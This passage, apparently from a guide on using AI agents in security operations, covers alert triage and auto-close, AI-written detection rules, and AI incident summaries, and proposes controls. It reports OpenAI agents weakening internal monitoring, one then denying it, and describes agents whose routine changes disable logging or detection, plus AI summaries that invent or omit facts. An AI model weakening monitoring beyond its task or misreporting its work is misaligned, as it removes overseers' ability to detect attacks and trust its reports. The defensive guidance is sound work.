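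The Strategist's instructions describe closing an alert as the higher-stakes decision, call for different search terms or time windows when a search comes back empty, and state that a lack of supporting events does not make an alert benign. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of these instructions from that of the Executor's records, but a team with an existing triage agent could try both changes before paying for a four-part system.

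### How far to trust the 3.1%

Two web-server rules raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH, and neither raised any of the harmless alerts in the sample. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed only five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, beating AIDA, which missed seven. Nobody could have known to choose those rules in advance, and the filter would be useless on another network, but its result shows how little variety the test contains. AIDA missed 3 of the 220 web-scanning alerts and 4 of the other 5. Three of its seven misses were nearly impossible to distinguish from harmless activity by the log line alone, because an otherwise identical harmless line appeared elsewhere in the logs.

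The researchers also tested AIDA on the same alerts where failures had inspired its design. They adjusted its instructions on 170 separate alerts, but these came from the same four days. A second scenario, with more varied attacks, provides better evidence. AIDA missed one of its 20 attacks among 337 alerts, after searching for a web address that appeared only once in a larger sweep. The Strategist, Adversary and Judge all accepted the incomplete result. Twenty attacks are too few to distinguish a 3% miss rate from a 15% one.

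Live queues also contain a far smaller share of attacks. At the supercomputing center's rate of 100 attacks per million alerts, AIDA with the same error rates would miss about three of those attacks and escalate the other 97 along with nearly 12,000 harmless alerts, so fewer than 1% of escalations would be attacks.

Results also depend heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 was about eighteen months old when the study appeared, and newer models may do better. In the smaller test, AIDA did as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a model small enough to run on a company's own hardware, as with GPT-4.1, but with Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly the same size as Qwen, it missed 91% of attacks. A vendor that changes the model behind a triage product has in effect supplied a new product, even if the interface looks the same. Tsegai and colleagues recommend using AIDA to support analysts and advise against letting it make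 decisions alone.

### Newer models and real alerts

Newer models did much better on SIABench, a benchmark that Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues published in March 2026 in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*. Its triage test has 135 network alerts, 55 of them attacks. GPT-5 missed three attacks and escalated no harmless alerts, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed one and escalated seven. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini missed eight and escalated 34.

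Part of the improvement probably comes from SIABench's setup. Each alert came with a recording of the relevant network traffic, so the agent never had to decide which logs to search and had much less opportunity to make the empty-search mistake. These results are somewhat encouraging for a SOC whose alerts already arrive with the right evidence, but ALERT-BENCH is more relevant to one whose agent has to find the evidence.

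Amazon Web Services tested its own agent on replayed cloud incidents. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent missed 14 of 475 attacks (2.9%) and escalated 85 of 319 harmless alerts. The paper gives a miss rate of 10–15% for experienced human analysts but doesn't explain how it was measured. The 794 cases were variations on 129 incident patterns, so the test was less varied than its size suggests. The agent closed 83% of harmless alerts about misconfigured systems but only 48% of those about malicious files, for which it had less detailed logs.

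The differences between alert classes are even clearer in *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026), which used real alerts from a large company's SOC. The system rewrites an agent's instructions for one class of alert until the agent misses no threats among 100 past cases. If no version achieves this, the class stays with human analysts. Chen, Long and Wang then tested the chosen instructions on 150 later alerts of the same class. The table gives averages over three runs, with the last column calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

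| Alert class | Threats in the later test | Threats missed | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 0% | 34% |
| Suspicious process on a computer | 60 | 19% | 76% |
| Theft of password hashes | 19 | 0% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 0% | 98% |

For suspicious processes, the agent missed none of the 40 threats in the past cases but almost a fifth of those in the later ones. The past cases could not reveal this weakness because the system had shaped the instructions to fit them. The best-looking result, in the last row, is based on only five threats. An agent that misses four threats in ten would still catch five in a row about 8% of the time. The labels were also the analysts' everyday decisions, so if an analyst had closed a real attack, the test would count the agent as correct for closing it too.

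Evidence from agents in daily use is scarcer. Few of the 87 core studies in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues come from working SOCs. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues built a triage agent for a university SOC and followed its use on 108 real tickets between late April and July. The agent could search but not change anything, and analysts closed the tickets. They filed the same verdict as the agent on 72 tickets, or 67%. In all seven outright conflicts, the agent had labelled the alert malicious and the analyst labelled it benign.

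The agent judged 38 alerts benign, and analysts agreed every time. These are the alerts that auto-close would have affected, so the result is encouraging. But the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and read its report before deciding. When almost every alert in a queue is harmless, 38 that look benign will usually be benign whatever the agent does.

Local knowledge explained many of the other disagreements. Analysts closed 26 of the 40 alerts that the agent had called uncertain, and 15 of these concerned a tunneling service. The analysts knew that students at the university often run such tunnels, but the agent had no source for this information. An agent that stops at "uncertain" here is working properly. It becomes a problem if a manager, annoyed by the extra tickets, has "uncertain" treated as "benign".

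### Granting auto-close one class at a time

The same agent can be reliable on one kind of alert and poor on another, so it makes little sense to turn on auto-close for a whole queue. A SOC can instead turn it on separately for each kind of alert, starting with those where a company record can show whether the activity was legitimate. The impossible-traveler alert is a reasonable candidate if the company keeps good VPN logs.

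The company should define the class of alerts the agent may close using fields that software can read from the alert itself, such as the rule number and account type. If the agent decides which class an alert belongs to, it also decides whether it may close that alert. The company might at first let the agent close only traveler alerts on ordinary staff accounts and exclude administrator and finance accounts, because a stolen session on those could do more damage.

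#### Replaying past cases

The team next runs the agent on old alerts from the class, including every known attack. The agent must see only what the logs contained when the alert fired. If it can search old tickets, it may find the analyst's conclusion and copy it. Someone should also recheck a sample of the old closures, since an agent that repeats analysts' past mistakes will otherwise score well.

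Cases used to adjust the agent's instructions cannot also be used to test it, as the suspicious-process result shows. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing on later data and measuring how much of the queue a tool removes at a fixed false-negative rate. For example, the team could adjust the agent on alerts from January to June, set a limit of 5% on missed attacks, and test it on alerts from July to September.

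The number of attacks in the test matters more than the number of alerts. If the AI catches all n attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, by the same calculation as for the fifty laptop isolations. Showing that it misses fewer than 5% of attacks therefore takes about 60 attacks without a miss. Few companies have records of 60 stolen sessions. They can add simulated ones, as Amazon did by replaying real incident patterns in test accounts, but near-identical copies of one attack add little evidence. If the team can't assemble a convincing set, analysts should keep handling that class of alerts.

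#### Running silently beside analysts

The agent then works on live alerts while analysts handle the same alerts without seeing its verdicts. If analysts see the verdicts, as they did in the university study, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the agent is right. Someone who took no part in the original decision should check the logs for each disagreement, because either the agent or the analyst could be wrong.

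A silent run is good at exposing practical problems, such as a renamed log field or an account without access to the VPN records, but it is less good at measuring missed attacks. If a class of alerts produces 200 a day and one in 10,000 is an attack, an attack arrives every 50 days on average, so a month may well pass without one. Seeded tests, which place cases with known answers in the live queue, can help measure how often attacks are missed.

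#### Setting a minimum of evidence

For each class of alert, the team writes down what the agent must find before it can close one. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) uses separate criteria for seven kinds of alert and escalates if any applicable check calls for it. But it also lists "undetermined", meaning insufficient evidence, among the outcomes that need no action. If the agent closes alerts automatically, undetermined ones have to go to an analyst.

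Closing a traveler alert might require all of the following:

- The Singapore address is on the company's own list of VPN addresses.
- The VPN log contains a session for this employee through that address at 9:40.
- The sign-in came from a device that the company manages.
- The account's activity log for the next 30 minutes returns records, and they include no new mail-forwarding rule or login method.

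An ordinary program should check these conditions against the logs, using the agent's output only to find the relevant records. That way, the agent can't get an alert closed just by giving a persuasive explanation. An empty search never satisfies a condition by itself. The last condition delays closing by half an hour, but a harmless alert can wait.

The ticket should keep the original records along with the agent's description of them. The university analysts distrusted text summaries of search results, even correct ones, and used the agent far more once its tools attached screenshots of the original pages. The screenshots came from the tools, so the model couldn't make them up as it could a text summary. Saved records also let a later reviewer check the decision to close an alert without repeating the investigation.

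#### Escalating when a data source is down

An agent may be unable to tell whether a search returned nothing because nothing happened or because the log is broken. The simplest safeguard is to run a search with a known answer. The traveler alert exists because the sign-in service logged an event at 9:40, so a search for that event should return it. If it doesn't, the log is late or unavailable, or the query is wrong, and the alert should stay open. Every other log the agent relies on needs a similar test, such as a search for a harmless event that a script writes to the VPN log every five minutes.

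Timeouts, malformed answers and refusals should also send the alert to an analyst. Jajodia and colleagues had to work around policy-violation errors from GPT-5 during their tests, and a model's refusal to analyze an attack doesn't show that the attack is harmless. A long log outage could send thousands of alerts to analysts at once, so the software can hold them and try again when the log returns. The hold needs a deadline, perhaps two hours, after which analysts receive the alerts, starting with those that involve the most important accounts.

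#### Withdrawing permission

Chen and colleagues use two triggers for reconsidering an agent's instructions after deployment. One is any missed threat in a sample of closed alerts, and the other is a significant drop in accuracy. The second can give a warning before anyone has confirmed a missed attack. A SOC should write its own list before it switches on auto-close, since it is hard to be strict about a tool that has already saved everyone hours of work. It might withdraw permission for a class if:

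- anyone finds a real attack among the closed alerts, whether through sampling, a seeded test or an incident
- the share of alerts that the agent closes changes sharply, for example from 60% to 80% in a week
- the vendor changes the model, or the team changes the agent's instructions or tools
- the detection rule or the format of a log changes
- attackers start using a technique that would meet the conditions for closing, such as signing in through the company's own VPN
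- six months have passed since the last full test

The shift lead should be able to withdraw the AI's permission to close a class of alerts immediately, without a meeting, and those alerts then go back to analysts. The SOC needs enough analysts to handle them, or it will be under pressure to leave auto-close running after a missed attack. A practical condition for granting permission is therefore that analysts handle the whole class by hand for one day every month.

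## Putting AI-written detection rules and monitoring changes into service

Even a perfect triage agent processes only the alerts that detection rules raise. Language models now write those rules too. An analyst can paste in a report about a new attack and have a finished rule a minute later.

Many teams write rules in Sigma, a text format that a converter turns into a search for whichever monitoring product the company runs. This invented rule looks for a common sign of a hijacked mailbox, a new setting that forwards mail to an address outside the company:

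```
title: Mail forwarding to an outside address
logsource:
    product: mailserver
    service: audit
detection:
    selection:
        action: 'forwarding_rule_created'
    filter:
        target_address|endswith: '@example.com'
    condition: selection and not filter
falsepositives:
    - Staff who forward mail to a contractor
level: medium
```

The `title` appears on the alert, and `logsource` identifies the logs to search. Under `detection`, `selection` matches events that record a new forwarding setting, and `filter` matches those that forward to the company's own domain. The `condition` tells the rule to raise an alert when an event matches `selection` but not `filter`. Of the last two entries, one lists the harmless causes that analysts should expect, and the other sets the alert's severity.

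### Valid rules that don't work

A monitoring product will usually load any rule that follows the format, even one that can't do its job.

If the mail server stores the event type in a field called `operation` but the AI-written rule looks for `action`, the rule will load but never match anything. A wrong field name in a filter can instead cause false alarms. If the rule is meant to ignore internal recipients but checks for them in `target_address`, a field the logs don't have, many products will filter out nothing, and the rule will fire whenever an employee forwards mail to a colleague. *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (2025) tested for this kind of mistake in AI-written searches in KQL, Microsoft's language for querying logs. On independently written requests, 96.4% of the searches had valid syntax, but only 83.1% also fitted the tables and fields in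 the logs.

A rule can also match too much, as this one would if the AI left out the filter. *Sigma-Hunter* (Davaslioglu and Kompella, 2026) gives a real example. A human-written rule detected one download program opening a local file by requiring both the program's name and a file address in the command. The version by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, required only the file address, so it would match any program that used one. It scored 10 out of 10 for syntax and for field names, but 4 for selectivity.

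Finally, a rule may match only the example the AI worked from. If the AI sees one hijacked mailbox and writes a rule for the exact address the attacker used, the attacker can avoid the rule by opening a new account. In *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025), 80% of the AI-written YARA rules, which use a format for recognizing malicious files, caught fewer than 10 packages each. Narrow rules are useful because they rarely raise false alarms, but a team with hundreds of them may overestimate its coverage.

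### How AI-written rules compare with human ones

Sublime Security, which sells email protection, tested its rule-writing agent against its human experts. In *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025) hid one human-written rule at a time from the agent and gave it a single malicious email that the hidden rule would have caught. They then ran the hidden rule and the agent's rule on about 45,000 emails. The table shows four of the eleven pairs. The totals are added up from the published results and count an email twice if two rules caught it.

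| Target of the rule | Malicious emails found, human rule | Malicious emails found, AI rule | False alarms, human rule | False alarms, AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake voicemail notice | 304 | 6 | 40 | 0 |
| Business fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| Script hidden in an attached image | 276 | 239 | 0 | 0 |
| Impersonation of Coinbase | 33 | 116 | 2 | 16 |
| All eleven | 3,345 | 740 | 66 | 16 |

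The AI rules found 22% as many malicious emails as the human-written rules. They raised fewer false alarms, but only because they matched fewer emails; about 98% of matches were malicious for both sets. Bertiger and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the humans, who wrote their rules from many examples. Their scoring formula, however, favors the AI. It rewards precision and finding emails that no other rule caught, but doesn't penalize missed emails, so the AI's voicemail rule scored higher than the human one even though it found 6 emails and the human rule found 304.

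Rules written from one example aren't always so narrow. In *RuleAutoPilot*, Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu (2026) had a model write rules for Suricata, a tool that inspects network traffic, from single recordings of malware. They scored the rules by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and treated the connections flagged by expert-written rules as the right answers. On other samples from the same malware family, the AI rules scored 0.67 and the experts' rules 0.75. Malware probably repeats its network behavior more closely than scammers repeat their wording. On 200 recordings, replacing the open model gpt-oss-120b with Claude Opus 5 raised the score from 0.524 to 0.656. These scores may slightly understate the quality of the AI rules, because a rule would lose points for catching malware traffic that the experts had missed.

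People who review AI-written rules have judged them more harshly. *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 open models on writing rules for Snort, a similar tool. The best large models produced rules that compiled up to 90% of the time, but ten security specialists judged only 37.5% of the rules from one chosen model fit to deploy. One rule watched port 22 for a service that runs on port 2222, and another detected one protocol but named a different one in its alert message. The study is small and its models are now old. Only four of the ten specialists had at least three years' experience, and those four were the harshest, rejecting rules in 11 of 16 judgments.

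Meng, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task*, compared human rules with those from four AI methods across three rule languages and three kinds of request. The human rules ranked first in all nine combinations. By the paper's fitted scores, a human rule would beat one from the best AI method about 73% of the time. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the rules, though it agreed with three human experts nearly as often as they agreed with each other. A bigger problem is that the requests were derived from the human rules, so those rules naturally fit them well. The researchers also did not run any of the rules.

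*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft benchmark, gives agents threat reports and logs from staged attacks, asks them for working Sigma and KQL rules, and runs the rules they write. The best of 16 model configurations scored 0.637 out of 1, and Microsoft later reported a top score of 0.685 after adding Claude Mythos Preview. The original 16 averaged 0.585 for attacks on Linux machines but 0.282 for cloud attacks, where an agent has to connect events from several logs. A rule linking a strange sign-in to a new forwarding setting would fall into this harder group. Because 35% of the marks are for steps such as finding the right report, the scores are not detection rates. No humans attempted the tasks for comparison.

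A specialized system can help write detection rules from threat reports. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) reports full coverage of 83%, compared with 74% for an earlier system. Full coverage means that a rule's logic is equivalent to that of a reference rule. Models are useful for drafting rules, but these scores can't show whether a particular rule will work on a particular company's logs.

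### What a small false-match rate costs

A company that logs 50 million events a day needs very precise detection rules. A rule that wrongly matches 0.001% of events raises 500 false alerts a day, and one that wrongly matches 0.01% raises 5,000. Even if the first rule also caught one real attack every day, which would be a lot, only 1 in 501 of its alerts would be real.

Small tests can't detect rates like these. A rule with a false-match rate of 0.01% would most likely match nothing in a test of 1,000 harmless events. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001%, a team needs about 300,000 harmless events without a match, using the same 3/n calculation as for missed attacks.

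A published false-positive rate applies only to the kind of item it was measured on. *Trident* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to write 13,998 malware rules, and one example rule wrongly flagged 158 of 7,006 samples, or 2.3%. That rate is per program, so it can't be multiplied by 50 million log events to estimate false alerts. The rule may still be useful within Trident, where confidence in a detection rises as more rules flag the same program. If the rule triggered alerts on its own, it would produce too many false alerts for most companies.

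A rule that never fires is harder to notice than a noisy one, because analysts would also see no alerts if the network were quiet. It can stay in the list for years and be counted as coverage.

### Releasing a rule in stages

The same procedure works for new rules, edits and exclusions, whoever wrote them:

1. Parse the rule with the monitoring product's own software, and check that recent logs contain every field it uses.
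2. Run it on recorded attacks, including some that the AI never saw.
3. Replay 30 days of normal logs and read the matches.
4. Run it silently on live logs for a week or two, recording matches without alerting anyone.
5. Release it to a few machines or accounts before the rest.
6. Name an owner who will answer for both its false alarms and its silence.
7. Set an expiry date.

Rehman and colleagues measured what the first three kinds of check contribute by adding them one at a time. Their system sends a rule that fails a check back to the model for up to three repairs and discards it if it still fails.

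| Checks applied | Rules that load | F1 against expert rules | Harmless recordings that raise an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 0.443 | 0.091% |
| Parsing | 85.2% | 0.456 | 0.091% |
| Parsing and attack replay | 85.2% | 0.537 | 0.128% |
| Parsing, attack replay and harmless replay | 85.3% | 0.539 | 0.006% |

Checking that the rules parsed barely improved detection. Replaying the attack against them produced most of the improvement, but it also increased false alarms, because a broad rule is more likely to fire on the attack and so pass the test. Only testing on harmless traffic exposed the rules that were too broad. A team that tests rules only on attacks will therefore tend to approve rules that raise too many false alarms.

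As with triage agents, engineers can't test the AI's output on the same cases that shaped it. To test the mail-forwarding rule, an engineer could forward mail from a test mailbox to several outside addresses, using both the web page and the phone app, for example.

Replaying a rule over thirty days of logs should cover events that a shorter replay would miss, such as month-end payroll and monthly software updates. Someone has to read the matches, because logs assumed to be normal may contain an undiscovered attack. An AI that keeps adding exclusions until the replay returns no matches could exclude a real intruder. If there are too many matches to read, the rule is too noisy to release.

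A silent run can then expose practical problems with the live logs, as it does for a triage agent. A limited release matters most for rules that run on the protected machines, because a bad rule there can do more harm than missing an attack.

CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 19, 2024, shows how much damage a bad detection update can do, although no AI was involved. The company sent its Windows security software a new file describing suspicious behavior to look for. The file used 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already affected 8.5 million computers, many of which needed repair by hand.

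The file had passed an automated check. According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published that August, the checking program was also written on the assumption that the software supplied 21 fields. Earlier files had worked because they accepted any value in the last field, so the software never had to read it. The check missed the error because it relied on the same wrong assumption as the file, much as a model that invents a field name may later approve a rule that uses it.

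Afterward, CrowdStrike made the software check how many fields it had before reading one, corrected the checking program and expanded its tests. It also began releasing detection content in stages, gave customers more control over when they receive it, and hired outside firms to review its code. Staged release would have limited the damage even if every other check had failed, because the first crashes would have stopped the rollout.

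Rules and exclusions should have an owner and an expiry date, because log formats change and the reason for a rule can disappear. An exclusion can expire automatically, because the worst result is a burst of alerts that people will notice. But if a detection rule expires automatically, the company loses coverage without any sign of it. When a detection rule reaches its expiry date, the owner should instead have to repeat the tests, and the rule should keep running until they do.

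### When AI closures justify suppressing a rule

Teams often decide which rules to suppress by looking at how analysts closed past alerts. This is sensible until an AI supplies the closures.

Suppose a rule raises 50 alerts in a month, two of them for real attacks, and a triage agent closes all 50 as benign. The next month, the agent reads that history before judging new alerts, which makes it even more likely to close them. An engineer then asks another model which rules create the most noise, and it recommends suppressing this one because all 50 of its alerts were closed as benign. Those 50 verdicts came from the same agent, so they aren't independent evidence that the rule is noisy. The engineer accepts the recommendation, and the third attack raises no alert.

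Elastic, which sells monitoring software, describes a system in its own SOC that has some of the same features. Before its agents judge an alert, they receive the closures of cases on the same rule from the previous 30 days, and they are told to treat the analyst's chosen reason as the truth. The investigating agent also suggests how to tune the rule. Analysts still close the cases, but they see the AI's summary first and can accept it with one click, which also fills in the closure notes.

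Elastic reports that agreement between the AI's verdicts and the analysts' closure reasons rose from 60% to 92% after the agents started receiving this history and other context. The context may well have improved the verdicts, and the history includes analysts' corrections, which can stop an agent from repeating a mistake. But the analysts see the AI's output first, as in the university study, so some of the rise may come from them checking less.

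A team can break the loop by tracking where each label came from. For every closure, it should record who made the decision, whether that person had seen an AI verdict, and which logs they opened. Each month, an analyst who hasn't seen the AI's verdicts uses the original logs to judge a random sample of each rule's closures. The team uses only these independently checked labels to measure the agent's accuracy, give it examples of past cases or justify suppressing a rule. Unchecked closures can stay in the archive, but the team should mark them as unchecked for any agent that reads them.

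Even an accurate alert history is weak evidence for suppressing a whole rule. A rule that raises 50 alerts a month and catches one intruder a year will raise only harmless alerts in eleven months out of twelve. A better reason for an exclusion is a specific cause that someone can confirm, such as a backup server that contacts the same address every night. The exclusion should cover only that server's connections to that address.

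Suppressing alerts after the rule has raised them also helps. Ndichu and colleagues call this filtering and distinguish it from tuning the detection system itself. Filtered alerts never reach the analysts' queue, but the team can store them and sample them later. If someone instead edits the rule so that it no longer matches the activity, it raises no alerts to sample.

### Monitoring changes made during other work

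Some of the most damaging changes to monitoring look like routine changes to something else. A company asks a coding agent to reduce its cloud bill, and the agent cuts log retention from a year to a week. Another agent, asked to tidy up a program, renames `target_address` to `recipient`, which disables the mail-forwarding detection rule even though the rule itself hasn't changed. A third rebuilds a server from a newer template that lacks the log-forwarding program. Each agent completes its task, and a reviewer who checks only whether the bill fell or the program still works will approve the change.

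OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken internal monitoring, and that one had wrongly denied it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

Monitoring settings need a separate owner because monitoring often looks like part of the problem to anyone doing other work. It costs money, slows programs down and fills the screen with warnings. The people who asked for the work have a deadline and usually lose nothing that day if a log disappears. The monitoring team has an incentive to keep monitoring intact, so it should hold the only accounts that can change detection rules, log storage and alert destinations. An agent doing other work should run under an account without those permissions. If settings are stored with ordinary code, the code host can require the monitoring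 team's approval for any change to those files.

No list of files will cover everything, because almost any program can write a log entry that some rule depends on. The team therefore also needs an alarm on silence, which goes off when expected data stops arriving. For a busy log, it can be a simple timer. If events arrive independently at an average rate of λ per minute, the chance of seeing none for t minutes is:

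e^(−λt)

For a log that averages one event a minute, ten silent minutes would happen by chance only about 0.005% of the time, so an alarm after ten minutes is reasonable. A log that averages one event an hour would need ten silent hours for the same confidence. Real events also come in bursts and drop off at night. For quieter logs, it's better to raise the alarm when one of the scripted test events described earlier goes missing.

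A timer won't detect a renamed field, because the events keep coming, so the team can also track how often each field that a rule uses has a value. If `target_address` has a value in every forwarding event on Monday and in none on Tuesday, the team can tell that something has changed even if nobody reported it.

The most complete test triggers the rule itself. Once a day, a script turns on forwarding from a test mailbox to an outside test address, and the alert should reach the queue within, say, fifteen minutes. If it doesn't, the owner gets a message, whether the fault is in the log, the field, the rule or an exclusion. The script and the alarm that sends this message should run on a system that the agents can't change, and the message should not depend on the monitoring system for delivery. Otherwise, one careless change could stop both the monitoring and the alarm.

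## Using AI summaries and advice during an incident

Once an analyst escalates an alert, responders need to find out quickly what happened. A single incident can leave millions of log entries, so they may start with an AI summary. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 SOC analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help making sense of data and building context. Asking for this kind of help seems safer than asking for a verdict, because the analyst still makes the decision, but an explanation can also mislead the analyst.

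Suppose an incident lead joins a call at 2 a.m. and finds 40,000 log lines and a five-sentence summary. The lead reads the summary. If it blames a phishing email, the team searches mailboxes and will probably find a suspicious email, since large companies receive them every day. Meanwhile, nobody examines the unpatched server that the attacker actually used. Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs, who works on incident response, says that bad AI predictions hurt performance much more than good ones improve it. Salter (2026), in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, quotes her making this point, which she took from another speaker's talk. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.)

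The summary also spreads when a responder pastes it into the ticket, the next shift copies the ticket into a handover note, and a manager uses the note for an executive update, perhaps with a model's help. Some practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that they already use models to draft executive summaries. By the afternoon, all three documents list the phishing email as the cause. A reader could mistake this for independent confirmation, although all three repeat one sentence from the AI.

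Good writing can hide factual errors from reviewers. Cisco warned that long AI-written reports can contain "significant inaccuracies, unusual conclusions, and inconsistent writing styles", according to TechRadar's *Cisco tried using AI to write security incident reports*. But when Cisco put a sample report through its quality process without revealing that an AI had written it, the peer reviewer, editor and manager all praised it. The peer reviewer noticed that it had far fewer typos than usual, which doesn't show that the report was accurate, though it may well have been.

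### Four errors in one short summary

This invented log returns to the impossible-traveler alert, this time with a real attacker:

```
 1  09:02  sign-in         m.roux   Lyon, company laptop
 2  09:31  sign-in         a.klein  Singapore, unknown device
 3  09:40  sign-in         m.roux   Singapore, same device as line 2
 4  09:44  forwarding on   m.roux   to an outside address
 5  09:51  files opened    m.roux   212 in the Payroll folder
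 6  10:05  alert           m.roux   impossible traveler
 7  10:13  end sessions    m.roux   failed (timeout)
 8  10:20  password reset  m.roux   by help desk
 9  10:24  forwarding off  m.roux   by help desk
10  10:31  mail read       m.roux   Singapore, session from 09:40
```

An AI tool might summarize it like this:

> At 9:40, an attacker signed in to m.roux's account from Singapore, then moved on to a.klein's account. The attacker set up mail forwarding and copied 212 payroll files. The help desk reset m.roux's password at 10:20 and turned off the forwarding at 10:24. The attacker did not reach any other accounts.

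The summary has the order of events wrong. The attacker was in a.klein's account nine minutes before m.roux's, so a.klein's account is the better place to look for how the attack began, but a team that trusts the summary will start with m.roux's.

The word "copied" is made up, because line 5 records only that someone opened the files. This error could affect what the company tells its employees about their pay records.

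The summary's most dangerous error is leaving out line 7, which shows that the attempt to end m.roux's sessions failed, and line 10, which shows the attacker still reading mail 11 minutes after the password reset. Resetting a password doesn't always close open sessions. Omissions are hard to notice because the summary contains no wrong sentence to check.

The last sentence is an example of false certainty. It may be true, but the log covers only two accounts, and nobody has searched for sign-ins to the others.

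A corrected summary could read:

> Someone in Singapore signed in to a.klein's account at 9:31 (line 2) and to m.roux's at 9:40 (line 3). In m.roux's account, they turned on mail forwarding to an outside address (line 4) and opened 212 payroll files (line 5). The log does not show whether they copied any. An attempt to end m.roux's sessions failed (line 7). The help desk reset the password (line 8) and turned off the forwarding (line 9), but the 9:40 session was still being used to read mail at 10:31 (line 10). The log records no action to secure a.klein's account. Other accounts and anything after 10:31 were not examined.

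This version is longer and less reassuring, but the lead can see from it that ending the open session and securing a.klein's account are both urgent.

### How often summaries and diagnoses are wrong

In *DeepFaith*, Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026) measured errors like these in AI reports on simulated attacks. They split each report into claims and checked each claim against the evidence. With ordinary prompting, 32% of claims had no support. Their system supplies the evidence in labeled fields, tells the model to stay within it, and has the model rewrite any report that fails a check. This reduced unsupported claims to 8%, or 14% without the final check. In a separate analysis of 200 reports, the rate of invented events fell from 21.4% to 6.1%, and timing errors fell from 25.8% to 11.2%. Reports built from fixed templates rarely contained invented events (5.2%) but often left out critical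 evidence (22.5%).

The model was Llama 2 13B, from 2023, so a current model would probably make fewer errors even with ordinary prompting. A more lasting problem is that the check used outputs from other AI models as evidence. Those models estimated the stage of the attack and picked out important events, and if they were wrong, a report could repeat their mistake and still get a perfect score. The check also accepts any report in which at least 80% of the claims have support. In the paper's worked example, a report passes with 83%, so about one claim in six is unsupported, and that could be the claim that the attacker no longer has access.

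According to Phan and colleagues, *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) found that fully automatic summaries often omitted key details and introduced factual errors, and that summaries were more reliable when people helped produce them.

Diagnosing an incident's cause is harder than describing the incident. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as agents on 754 faults in two demonstration systems, a small online shop and a larger train-ticket service. The agents searched logs and settings, then named the faulty component and the type of fault. The researchers also recorded whether each agent had collected all the evidence needed to confirm the cause. The table shows three of the stronger models.

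| Model | Shop: correct diagnosis | Shop: complete evidence | Tickets: correct diagnosis | Tickets: complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 68% | 40% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78% | 65% | 53% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 57% | 63% | 51% |

GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% of the shop cases. These made up almost half of its correct answers. Wang and colleagues examined 100 such investigations from three models. In 73%, the agent stopped at a revealing log line without tracing it to the source. In another 22%, it guessed between causes that the evidence could not distinguish. In only 5%, it confirmed the cause by a valid route that the researchers hadn't listed.

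An agent can correctly guess which component failed and still lead an engineer to a bad repair. If a database stops saving payments, the agent may correctly identify the database as the source of the problem but never find the setting that made it read-only. Restarting the database would then leave the problem in place because the setting would not change.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of fault. In the ticket service, GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of the easy faults and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones. The hard faults were slowdowns that could leave every service looking healthy. The faults were all technical rather than attacks. The agents also chose from lists of possible components and fault types, which responders don't have in a real incident.

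*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict causes and repairs from five cloud systems' real incident reports, with details that gave away the answer removed. The models omitted technical details and made up plausible causes, and in one example a wrong cause still scored well. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), an Anthropic reliability engineer describes AI as very good at reading logs but still prone to confusing correlation with causation. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did much better than earlier models on SIABench's 25 incident investigations (Jajodia and colleagues), but still had a lot of room for improvement.

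Organizations often don't know how well their own agents perform. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,050 IT professionals by Splunk, which sells monitoring software. In the survey, 62% said they often use agents to find out why systems broke, and 56% could not measure the quality of the agents' output. Yet 58% said they could reliably catch invented answers. If the 56% and 58% are shares of the same respondents, at least 14% said they could reliably catch invented answers but could not measure output quality.

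### Amazon's outdated wiki

Models also advise people on what to do, and following wrong advice can damage a live system. Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. One was a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times and CNBC. Amazon then held what Rogelberg (2026) describes as a mandatory meeting about the outages.

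The Financial Times reported that an internal document for the meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that the phrase was gone by the time of the meeting. In documents that CNBC obtained, senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI weren't fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* adds that experienced staff would have to review AI-assisted code changes.

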